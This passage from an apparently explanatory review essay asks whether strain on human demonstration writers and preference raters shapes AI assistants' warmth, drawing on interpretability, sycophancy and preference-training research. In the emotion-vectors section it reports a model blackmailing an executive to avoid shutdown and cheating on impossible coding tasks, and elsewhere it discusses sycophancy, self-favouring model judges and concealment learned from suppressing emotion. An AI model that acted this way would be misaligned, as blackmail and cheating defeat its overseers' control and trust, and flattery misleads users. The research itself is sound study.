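Lu and colleagues also found that certain conversations, including emotional ones, moved models away from the assistant's usual position. An assistant's learned manner may therefore be least stable with users like the grieving traveler. If so, a few demonstrations of replies to distressed users might have little effect in the conversations they were meant for.

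### Emotion and masked emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, showing what a character felt without naming the emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The researchers emphasize that these vectors represent concepts of emotions, and that the study does not show whether the model feels anything.

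The vectors influence what the model does. In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it did so 22% of the time. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering toward "desperate" also led to more cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, sometimes with no sign of emotion in the text.

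The "loving" vector became more active as the assistant began to reply in all eight conversations that tested whether the user's emotion differed from the assistant's. The users' messages ranged from a complaint about a useless answer to news of a 3,000-year-old jar of honey. Steering the model further toward "loving" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away made it harsher. When a user said that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. With more "loving", it called the ability a gift and told the user to paint with intention.

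Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the finished model with its base model. The pattern of emotion vectors remained similar, with correlations of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active, and "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. When a user called the assistant basically perfect, the base model generated a reply about being flattered, whereas the finished model generated one about finding such praise a bit uncomfortable.

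This is nearly the opposite of forced cheer. If contractors' working conditions were making this model more effusive, other parts of its post-training more than offset the effect. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't isolate what human demonstrations contributed or show whether Anthropic used any for this model.

The study's evidence on masked emotion is the most relevant to the argument about eager replies. The researchers generated conversations in which a speaker felt one of 15 emotions but displayed another. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion but calmly tells a colleague that the other candidate will do well. The researchers were looking for a representation of the hidden feeling, but found what they call emotion deflection vectors, which become active when the situation implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express.

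When users insulted the assistant, it replied calmly, and the anger deflection vector became active but the ordinary anger vector did not. The deflection vector stayed inactive when users described injustices done to other people, which the assistant could openly condemn. This looks very much like the frustrated assistant that Marks and colleagues imagined, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't interpret the vector as hidden anger. When they steered fictional characters toward deflection, the characters typically denied their emotions. Steering toward deflection also had little or no effect on blackmail, although one might expect hidden anger to increase it. The researchers could not explain why the deflection vectors also responded to some strongly positive messages.

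The safest reading is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents its calm answer to an insult as leaving anger unexpressed. This fits the first half of the argument, that the model treats a composed reply as a display. The study provides no evidence that this makes the assistant more dishonest elsewhere, or that demonstrations taught it to respond this way, and it could have learned what restraint looks like from novels.

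Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach it to conceal them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes this as "a form of learned deception that could generalize in undesirable ways". The researchers based this prediction partly on emergent misalignment and did not test it by training a model this way.

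### Strain and other sources of warmth

None of these studies varied the conditions under which people wrote demonstrations. The training experiments mostly used data designed to have a specific fault, such as insecure code. The studies of finished or partly trained models did not separate the effect of human demonstrations from everything else. Together, the studies support the claim that models can learn a character from replies, but they don't show that strained writers teach a different character from rested ones.

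A model learns about its writers only from their text, so even a correct inference about character would describe the kind of person who typically writes such words rather than the actual writer. An exhausted contractor who is good at faking sincerity might therefore write demonstrations that seem more sincere than those of a contented contractor who follows the guidelines woodenly.

Traits can pass from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to them. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, in which researchers instruct a model to love owls and train a second model on long sequences of numbers that the first generates. In the original experiments, the effect depended on the two models sharing a base model. A contractor and a language model have no such common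 origin, so the effect gives little reason to think that a contractor's strain could pass to a model through text in which a human reader could not see it.

Pretraining is also a plausible source of an assistant's stock warmth, because the web is full of customer service emails, corporate apologies and advice from strangers. In the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because the AI understood them better. The base model replied, "I understand how meaningful our connection is to you", and said it was honored by the user's trust before expressing concern about isolation.

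Some of the stock warmth in a recent base model could still descend from demonstrations that contractors wrote for an older model. The base model that showed this warmth also described itself as an assistant created by Anthropic, so it had presumably read text by or about earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues note that such text seems to influence the characters that new assistants enact. However, nobody has traced a phrase from those older demonstrations to a newer base model.

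Models can also learn behavior from descriptions. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model trained on many statements that AI assistants are warm and patient might become warmer in the same way, without imitating any particular writer.

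Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. They caution that researchers may find it easier to recognize representations inherited from pretraining than ones created by post-training, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is. They also expect much larger amounts of post-training could make assistants less like their base models. But they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

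One possibility they describe would make an assistant's warmth independent of the demonstrations. A developer might train an assistant to keep users engaged, and the model might learn to try different characters and stay with whichever one holds the user's attention, even if none of those characters wants to hold it. For a lonely user, that could well be the warmest one. The assistant would then be warm because training had rewarded the effect of warmth on users, regardless of what the demonstration writers had written or how they had felt.

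## How raters' strain could enter preference data

Even if rested people wrote every demonstration, preference raters' strain could affect an assistant's manner by changing which replies they choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the fullest account of how this might happen. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, not a measured effect, and the numbers in their argument are illustrative.

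A rater state shift is a lasting, systematic change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control during the work. It becomes a rater state confound only if it affects the labels, so that a recorded preference reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgment of the replies. An exhausted rater whose choices stay the same has undergone a shift, but her labels contain no confound. Correlated rater state bias occurs when raters who work under the same conditions have similar confounds.

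Strain could reach preference labels in two ways. A rater might bring it from another assignment, such as labeling violent text for the same vendor, or develop it during preference work, when many prompts concern abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. They found no public record of how often the same people do both jobs.

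### From a rater's state to a reply's odds

Suppose raters compare two replies to the grieving traveler. One comforts her at length, and the other offers brief condolences and turns to the flight. Raters in their usual state split evenly, but 65% of strained raters choose the comforting reply. If strained raters produce a fifth of the labels, the share of all labels that favor it is

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53

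If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and that state changes their probability of choosing a reply by δ, the average probability across all labels changes by f × δ. Here that is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03.

To fit a preference of 53% instead of 50%, the reward model needs a difference between the two scores of

log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

where there was none before. If λ is the weight of the penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point during optimization (the β of the formula for InstructGPT), the best possible solution multiplies the odds of the comforting reply, relative to the other, by exp(0.12 / λ). With λ = 1 the factor is only 1.13. With λ = 0.1 it is about 3.3, so a model that used to give the two replies equally often would now give the comforting one 77% of the time.

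A weak penalty also magnifies raters' other preferences. If 70% of raters choose an accurate reply over an inaccurate one, the difference in scores is 0.85, and with λ = 0.1 the odds of the accurate reply rise by a factor of nearly 4,800. Strain of the assumed size would therefore matter mostly when raters otherwise find two replies about equally good. This could well happen with tone, since two replies may contain the same facts and differ only in how much of their text is about the user's feelings.

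The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits this pair exactly and that optimization reaches its ideal solution. A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so it would learn to favor comforting replies in general only if the same small shift recurred across many similar prompts.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared shift

Developers often collect many labels so that individual raters' errors cancel out. This works if the errors are independent and don't lean the same way. With 1,000 independent labels, the measured share favoring one kind of response typically differs from the true share by about 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 labels by about 0.16. But if strain moves the share from 50% to 53%, more labels only give a more precise estimate of 53%.

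Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a supply of distressing prompts may also err together. Survey researchers describe the consequence with the design effect, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the answers within a cluster are. For clusters of 200 raters and ρ = 0.1, D is 20.9. If each of 1,000 raters supplies one label, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about 48 independent labels (1,000 / 20.9). Nobody has measured ρ for preference raters, so 0.1 is only an example.

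The design effect changes the precision of the estimate but not the average shift, which is 0.03 whether ρ is 0 or 0.1. With about 48 effective labels, the typical error is 7 percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss a 3-point shift. Clustering also makes each dataset depend more on chance. If a workforce of 1,000 is divided into clusters of 200, a bad month at one vendor affects a fifth of the raters.

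The usual quality checks could also miss the problem. A developer who discards labels on which raters disagree will still keep those on which strained raters agree. Developers also test reward models on preference labels held back from training, but if the same strained workforce produced those labels, a reward model that has learned the effects of that strain will appear accurate.

Not all drift is shared, however. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labeled 200 images in sequence. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these workers because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is. But if preference raters drift at different times and in different directions, much of the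 effect will average out. The hypothesis therefore requires a cause that pushes many of them the same way.

### The replies strained raters might favor

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think strain would push raters toward replies that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them without reservation, mirror them, and stay with them for a long time before giving advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity." They reason partly from attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety. A distressed rater might therefore prefer a reply that offers these things, even though the reply is meant for someone else.

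They make five predictions:

1. The longer a rater's total exposure to distressing content, the more the rater prefers unconditionally validating replies.
2. In trained models, the pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness and weakest on neutral requests for information.
3. Models whose raters were different people working under different conditions diverge most on traumatic subjects and resemble one another on neutral ones.
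4. In reply to distressed users, affected models validate far more than they redirect, compared with models trained under standard conditions.
5. When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, as when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Even with those records, a correlation would not confirm it, because raters with long exposure may also have received different tasks. The other four predictions concern finished models, which could show the predicted pattern for other reasons.

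The comparison behind the second prediction is especially weak. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast their pattern with a general increase in warmth that is about equal on all prompts. But a developer who wants warmth only where it suits the context will also get more of it in replies about bereavement than in replies about spreadsheets, whether or not the raters are tired. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that training data, objectives or system prompts (standing instructions to a model) could produce the same difference, and that attributing it to strain would require data on raters or a controlled experiment.

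### Measures and the planned pilot

The audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests, and the borderline between support and safety refusal. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times, both with and without a system prompt. A program would classify each sentence in a reply as validating the user, asking a question, or redirecting the user toward advice or help. In the table, V, Q and R are the numbers of validating, questioning and redirecting sentences in a reply.

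| Measure | How it works | Expected in replies to distress |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional validation | Phrases per 100 tokens, compared with human replies | High |
| Hedging | Hedges and qualifiers per 100 tokens | Low |
| Clinical language | Mentions of therapy, coping strategies and similar subjects; share of longer passages framed this way | Low |
| Validation to questions | (V + 1) / (Q + 1) | Well above 1 |
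| Validation to redirection | (V + 1) / (R + 1) | Well above 1 |
| Mirroring | Similarity of the emotion words in prompt and reply | High |
| Opening acknowledgment | Share of replies that acknowledge feelings in the first sentence | High |
| Onset of validation | Position of the first validating sentence, from 0 (start) to 1 (none) | Near 0 |
| Refusal | Share and style of refusals on borderline prompts | Few, and supportive in tone |

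A reply to the traveler with three validating sentences, no questions and one sentence about rebooking would score 4 for validation to questions and 2 for validation to redirection. Several measures depend on the same sentence classifier, so its errors could affect all of them. Comparing the model with humans is also difficult because the proposed source is peer support forums, where people may validate one another so freely that even a very effusive model would not stand out.

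The pilot would try these measures on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. The first version has learned only from demonstrations, the second has also learned from preference labels, and the third has had further training on tasks with checkable answers. With five replies to each prompt, the three versions would produce 3,000 replies.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set thresholds in advance. The automatic classifications must agree with independent human ones (a chance-corrected agreement above 0.6). The measures must then rise and fall together as predicted. A combined score must also be higher for distress prompts than for neutral ones, and that gap must differ across the three versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

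Even if the pilot succeeded, it could not trace the pattern to anyone's working conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the newly generated reply pairs in Tulu 3's preference data, and it also wrote some of the demonstrations. The pilot could show only that preference training increases the pattern, possibly by passing on GPT-4o's own manner. A negative result would apply only to these versions of one model. The paper's version of September 30, 2026 still describes the pilot as a plan, and no published results are known.

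### Rater biases that do reach models

The later steps of the argument have better support, mostly from research on sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies that crowd workers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices.

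A reply's match with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that workers would choose it, though they also tended to favor truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The 3-point effect in the rater-state example would be substantial by that standard, about half as large as the strongest feature's.

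The effect on models was mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Choosing from more replies reduced two forms of sycophancy, although a reward model prompted to value truthfulness reduced them further. Some forms increased during Claude 2's actual training. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed too.

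Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why optimization can either increase or decrease sycophancy. When optimization is gentle, a behavior becomes more common if replies that show it score higher on average than replies that don't. When optimization is strong, a few replies with extremely high scores can reverse the result. For each of many prompts, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several new replies, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

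Their analysis also implies a limit on the effect of raters' strain, because optimization can amplify only what a model already produces some of the time. Multiplying the odds of the long, comforting reply by 3.3 would raise its share of a model's answers from 50% to 77%, but from 2% to only about 6%. Raters' strain would therefore have the most effect on a style that pretraining and demonstrations had already made common.

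These biases can arise without strain. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports bias even among attentive raters. The researchers secretly instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks. The workers missed more factual errors in assertive replies, and assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Yet in the first part of the study, workers caught more than 97% of the mismatched replies the researchers had planted to test their attention.

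Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. This is evidence that models learn raters' preference for confidence, but it is preliminary because Llama 2 differed from the other models in more than its preference data.

Later evidence on sycophancy is more complicated. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how far preferred and rejected replies validated the user in three datasets. In the Anthropic data, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five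 countries to study differences in values. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such contrasts partly to raters' different roles. For instance, the Anthropic workers had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Raters' preference for validation evidently varies, so working conditions could affect it, but the three projects also differed in their raters, prompts and instructions.

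*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of tweet labeling, comes closer to isolating the effect of working conditions. Changing the design of the labeling task changed both the share of tweets that people marked as hateful or offensive and the predictions of models trained on those labels. The researchers suspect that order and fatigue played a part, but they could not separate the possible causes. The workers also classified single tweets rather than comparing replies.

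### Whether mood or fatigue changes comparisons

According to a psychological theory described in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, people often simplify a judgment by asking themselves how they feel about the thing they are judging, and they can mistake a mood with another cause for a reaction to it. For example, people rated their lives as better after finding a coin in a copying machine. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) described something similar, saying that on days when the whole world seemed too sensitive, they might label a tweet as not hateful.

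These are judgments of one thing at a time. In a comparison, a bad mood that made both replies seem equally worse would have no effect, because the reward model uses only the difference between them. For the rater-state hypothesis to hold, strain has to change how much the rater values one feature, such as immediate comfort, relative to others.

Experiments that directly tested whether mood affects comparative choices give little evidence that it does, though they did not involve chatbots. Hanley, Boyce and colleagues (2016), in *Sad or Happy?*, showed 287 students in New Zealand happy, sad or neutral film clips and then had them choose between beaches that differed in water quality, fish stocks and distance. The clips changed the students' reported moods but had no significant effect on their preferences or on how random their choices were.

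*The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change* (Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 298 participants and used software to read their facial expressions. Again, mood had no significant effect on preferences, whether measured by participants' reports or by their faces. But the paper also cites studies that did find effects. In one, people who saw a reassuring picture were willing to pay more for wolf conservation than people who saw a worrying one. Fear is more relevant to a choice about wolves than sadness is to a choice about beaches, and sadness may be just as relevant when a rater chooses between two condolence messages. In the beach experiments, moods also came from several minutes of film, which is a poor substitute for months of strain.

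Fatigue may make choices less consistent without pushing them in any direction. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, reports some evidence that answers become more erratic as the number of comparisons nears or exceeds 20, but notes that this need not bias the results. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* also found that choices became more erratic toward the end, which the researchers interpreted as fatigue.

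Random choices weaken a preference but do not reverse it. Suppose 70% of attentive raters prefer the more accurate of two replies. If a fifth of the labels come from people who choose at random, the share falls to 66%, and the difference in reward estimated from the labels shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that their tweet labelers were working on autopilot, which could have a similar effect on comparisons. A rater who keeps clicking on the left-hand reply adds only noise if the software places replies at random.

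Some preferences shift in a consistent direction over a series of choices. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses chose between work schedules 12 times, and their aversion to losing whole weekends grew while their preferences about pay and night work stayed fairly stable. Fatigue might explain this, but the nurses may also have become clearer about what they wanted. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) did not find evidence of decision fatigue among professionals who assess patients by telephone. They criticize much of the earlier evidence for relying on patterns that researchers noticed only in retrospect.

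Tired raters could still introduce a bias by taking shortcuts. Confident wording and a warm first sentence are visible at a glance, whereas a factual error takes time to find. A rater with five minutes for an essay-length reply might still reward the warm opening but miss the error. The reward model would then learn to give warmth more weight relative to accuracy, even though the rater liked warmth no more than before. This is conjecture, but it assumes only that raters rush, which they often report, and not that they crave comfort.

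### Two opposite predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to reward intense, attentive comfort. Research on surface acting suggests that strained writers will instead display the warmth their job requires while paying little attention to the person. The traces of strain that researchers have measured in writing also suggest flatter, more generic text.

| | Strained raters, as the hypothesis has it | Strained writers, as surface acting suggests |
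|---|---|---|
| Opening | Immediate acknowledgment of feelings | A stock phrase of sympathy |
| Attention to the person | Close mirroring of the user's feelings | Little; the reply would suit almost anyone |
| What follows | More comfort, with advice delayed | Probably a quick move to the task |

Contractors who are too tired to write consoling replies may still like reading them. One might write a stock condolence to a traveler in a morning demonstration, then choose the most consoling reply when rating that afternoon. If a model is trained on both demonstrations and preference labels, their effects could partly cancel, or the labels could override the demonstrations.

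Strain might not make raters prefer more comforting responses. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people who had been targets of toxic content online had 1.483 times the odds of rating a new comment as toxic, while having witnessed such content multiplied the odds by 0.780. The paper suggests that targets may feel for other victims and that witnesses may have become desensitized. Repeated exposure to distressing prompts could likewise lead some raters to prefer gentle responses and make others impatient with them.

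Unless a direction is specified, the claim that strain leaves traces would therefore fit almost any result. An effusive assistant could be explained by raters who longed for comfort, a flat one by writers who were worn out, and one that is neither by the two effects canceling out. To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify in advance whether it concerns writers or raters, which prompts it covers, and which features of the text should increase or decrease.

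The proposed measures would only partly separate the two predictions, because a stock condolence would score much like heartfelt comfort on most of them. For example, "I am so sorry for your loss, and your frustration is completely understandable" acknowledges feelings at once, contains no hedges and validates without conditions. It may even count as mirroring, because "sorry" and "loss" are close in meaning to the words of almost any bereaved user. Telling the two apart would require measuring how specific the reply is, for instance whether it mentions that the traveler's father died on Sunday or would fit many other users equally well.

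## What review, AI-written data and model judges do to workers' traces

Other people usually check a demonstration before a model learns from it. Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) describes how content managers reviewed the replies that the company's demonstration writers produced. The managers approved a reply only if it fitted the conversation so far, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and broke no safety rules. They could correct grammar, structure or style themselves, but if a reply needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback.

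This kind of review catches many of a tired writer's mistakes, such as typos and missed instructions. It would probably let a generic condolence through, because a reply can meet all these criteria without mentioning anything specific to the user.

Review can make a stock phrase more common. Suppose 100 replies to distressed users include 50 that open with a stock condolence, 30 with sympathy specific to the user, and 20 with no sympathy. Reviewers who enforce a rule about warmth send back the last 20. If the project drops them, the stock condolence's share rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80). If the writers hurriedly add the stock condolence and resubmit, it rises to 70% (70 of 100). The cold replies may have come from exhausted writers, in which case review would have removed one trace of their strain while spreading the required tone.

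Meta also screened its writers for agreement with its judgments. In one test, candidates had to match the company's criteria on 80% of the answers. In another, they had to share the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Such screening reduces differences between writers, so the model learns mostly the habits they share.

The source of the data still mattered. Meta found that demonstrations from different vendors and platforms could lead to markedly different model performance. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found that one widely used set of human preference data gave much worse results than another, even after standard cleaning. Working conditions could partly explain both results, but so could hiring, instructions or the choice of prompts.

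### AI-written demonstrations

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 after 27,540. It had set aside millions of examples from other sources because a smaller number of its own worked better. The researchers then compared 180 human-written replies with replies from the partly trained model and found that the model's were often competitive. This suggested that people's time would be better used on preference labels.

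*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that AI models generated most of Llama 3's post-training data. The latest version of the model typically wrote 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preference labels picked the best one as the demonstration.

Raters' tastes can have a large effect at this step. Suppose a fifth of the model's replies open with a condolence, and the reward model always scores those highest. The chance that at least one of ten replies opens with a condolence is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and for thirty replies it is 99.9%. Nearly all the demonstrations would then open with one. Real reward models also score many other qualities, so the actual increase would be smaller.

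Meta also trained Llama 3 directly on raters' labels, with a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A penalty that weak could in theory greatly magnify a small shift in raters' preferences. But Meta discarded pairs in which the rater saw little difference between the replies. Strain should affect a rater's choice most in those pairs, so this routine quality filter may remove much of that effect.

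In the early rounds, the team noticed too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in the data. It removed or modified some examples and limited the share that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because models had written most of the data, the excess is poor evidence that human writers were under strain. The team's response also shows that developers can reduce a mannerism once they notice it, whatever its origin. Generic condolences with varied wording would be harder to find with rules that look for particular phrases.

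### Tone from written principles

A developer can also specify a tone without asking anyone to write in it. For Llama 2, Meta used context distillation, in which a model answers prompts with an added instruction and then trains on its answers with the instruction removed. One instruction described a "knowledgeable and empathetic assistant". Another specified an empathetic tone when giving support resources to victims of violence.

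Context distillation sometimes made replies generic. When a user asked why people thought they liked fried chicken, the model without context distillation listed possible reasons, while the model trained with it lectured the user about respecting differences. In this case, an instruction rather than a writer's fatigue made the reply formulaic.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, gave written principles a larger role. A model drafted replies to harmful requests, criticized them against a principle and rewrote them. Anthropic trained on the rewritten replies, then had a model compare further replies according to the principles. Human raters still labeled replies for helpfulness, and the rewriting model had already learned from such labels, so the raters' habits could still influence its wording.

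Anthropic later used a similar approach to train Claude's character. Claude generated replies to fit a list of traits, then ranked the replies by how well they fit, the company explained in 2024. Researchers checked the effect of each trait and adjusted the list. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training replaces standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as a step toward better role models for AI assistants. They also say that Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically.

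Some of Claude's warmth is therefore deliberate and need not have come from contractors performing it. But the principles can't specify every phrase, so a model that has to express warmth will draw on wording it has already learned, which may include wording from older assistants and customer service.

### How much people still write

Outsiders cannot calculate what share of the leading assistants' training data is human-generated. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad categories and named no datasets. PYMNTS reports that both companies list human-generated and synthetic data.

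Developers of open models publish more, and their accounts suggest that people now write few of the replies. Human annotations made up 2.4% of Llama 3's multilingual demonstration data, and most of these were prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes replacing answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses Olmo 3's recipe, reports 2.1 million examples in its imitation stage. Just over 300,000 of them come from WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with ChatGPT, which wrote the answers.

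Developers also reuse one another's data. *Motif 3* (2026) drew its demonstrations mainly from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets and added other collected and synthetic material. A mannerism in a popular dataset could therefore reach several assistants whose developers never hired the same workers.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic, AI-written one costs $0.01 to $0.02. For training in helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The researchers first trained models on the preferred reply in each pair as a demonstration, then on the full pairs. At every shared budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. With $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but for none of them on summarization.

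At these prices, a developer who spent 90% of the budget on human examples and 10% on synthetic ones would still get about 14 synthetic examples for each human one. Any trace of strain in the human examples would appear in at most about a fifteenth of the data.

A small share of human-written examples can still have a large influence if those examples come first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common procedure in which developers show a model a small set of human-written instructions and have it generate new tasks and answers. If the original set includes replies in a recognizable style, the model may reproduce that style in far more text than the workers wrote. LIMA's thousand examples suggest such a set need not be large.

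### Rubrics

Experts increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring replies. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that companies use contractors' rubrics both to teach and to evaluate models, and compares writing them to designing the bar exam. Dzieza interviewed people who write rubrics, people who grade the rubrics, and people who write ideal replies to match them. He links the demand for this work to disappointment with earlier chatbots, which had learned from human ratings to sound smart but remained unreliable.

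In a simple version, a model judge decides whether reply y to prompt x meets each criterion, and the score is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(x, y)

where cᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the number of points for that criterion. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose a hurried expert writes three criteria for the grieving traveler's message, and the judge scores two replies.

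| Criterion | Points available | Stock condolence and apology, then rebooking | Sympathy that mentions her father, then rebooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apologizes for her frustration | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to move the flight | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The assistant would learn to prefer the stock reply, even though the expert never wrote a condolence for it to imitate. If another criterion gave two points for responding to something particular in her message, the specific reply would win by 7 to 6. An expert with more time might well have thought of that criterion.

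Haste could have a wider effect if the expert pasted the same criteria into every task about a distressed user. A developer can use one rubric to score many attempts at the same prompt, so a careless criterion may do more damage than a careless demonstration. These effects are conjecture, because no known study has compared rubrics that experts wrote under different time limits. However, Mercor's contractors have had to write rubrics against shrinking time targets, which might produce such effects.

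Review may make rubrics more formulaic too. In the passage Longreads excerpted, Ruth Fowler describes typing rubrics into an online database and waiting on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. An expert who has to wait for that discussion has a reason to choose criteria that are easy to defend, such as whether a reply contains an apology.

### Model judges

A model judge doesn't get tired, so replacing human raters with one removes the rater's state as a direct source of bias. But Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. A judge with this bias would favor the style it had learned, which might include stock warmth that earlier contractors wrote or rewarded.

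Having the model judge vote more times would not help much, because its votes mostly repeat the same preference, as labels from raters with a shared bias do. The judge that labeled Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data voted 32 times on each pair, with the replies in random order. On helpfulness, an average of 91.9% of its votes matched its majority choice.

The researchers used a different judge to evaluate the finished models, and they compared its choices with those of two team members. On 50 comparisons of helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The judge was about as reliable as another person. It could still consistently favor one feature, such as an opening condolence, despite similar overall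 agreement.

A strict judge can also affect which prompts stay in the data. When Meta kept only the coding examples that earlier versions of Llama 3 had given perfect marks, the filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts, and performance fell. The team had to revise some of the hardest answers until they passed. A strict filter for tone might discard replies to the most painful messages, leaving fewer examples of how to answer someone like the traveler. The model judge that checked *Grove MoE*'s demonstrations could have had this effect, but no published evidence shows that it did.

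### Replies from older models

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists distillation, training one model on another's outputs, among the most widely used techniques in language model development. If an older assistant opens its replies with a stock condolence, a new model trained on those replies can learn to imitate the phrase, perhaps years after the contractors who first wrote it have left.

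A finished model can reproduce much of what it learned. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers generated about 930,000 examples that resembled a model's original post-training data and used them to train OLMo 2 7B. On all but one benchmark, it performed about as well as a model trained on the original data. But benchmarks measure ability, so this doesn't establish that mannerisms survive equally well. Developers can also stop mannerisms from passing between models by replacing older models' answers with a newer model's, as Olmo 3's developers did, unless the newer model uses the same phrases.

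Older assistants' conversations can also reach new models through pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* found that the way people write about AI in pretraining text affects how well aligned the resulting models are. A similar effect on warmth is plausible, but the finding concerns only alignment.

### Traits in unrelated data

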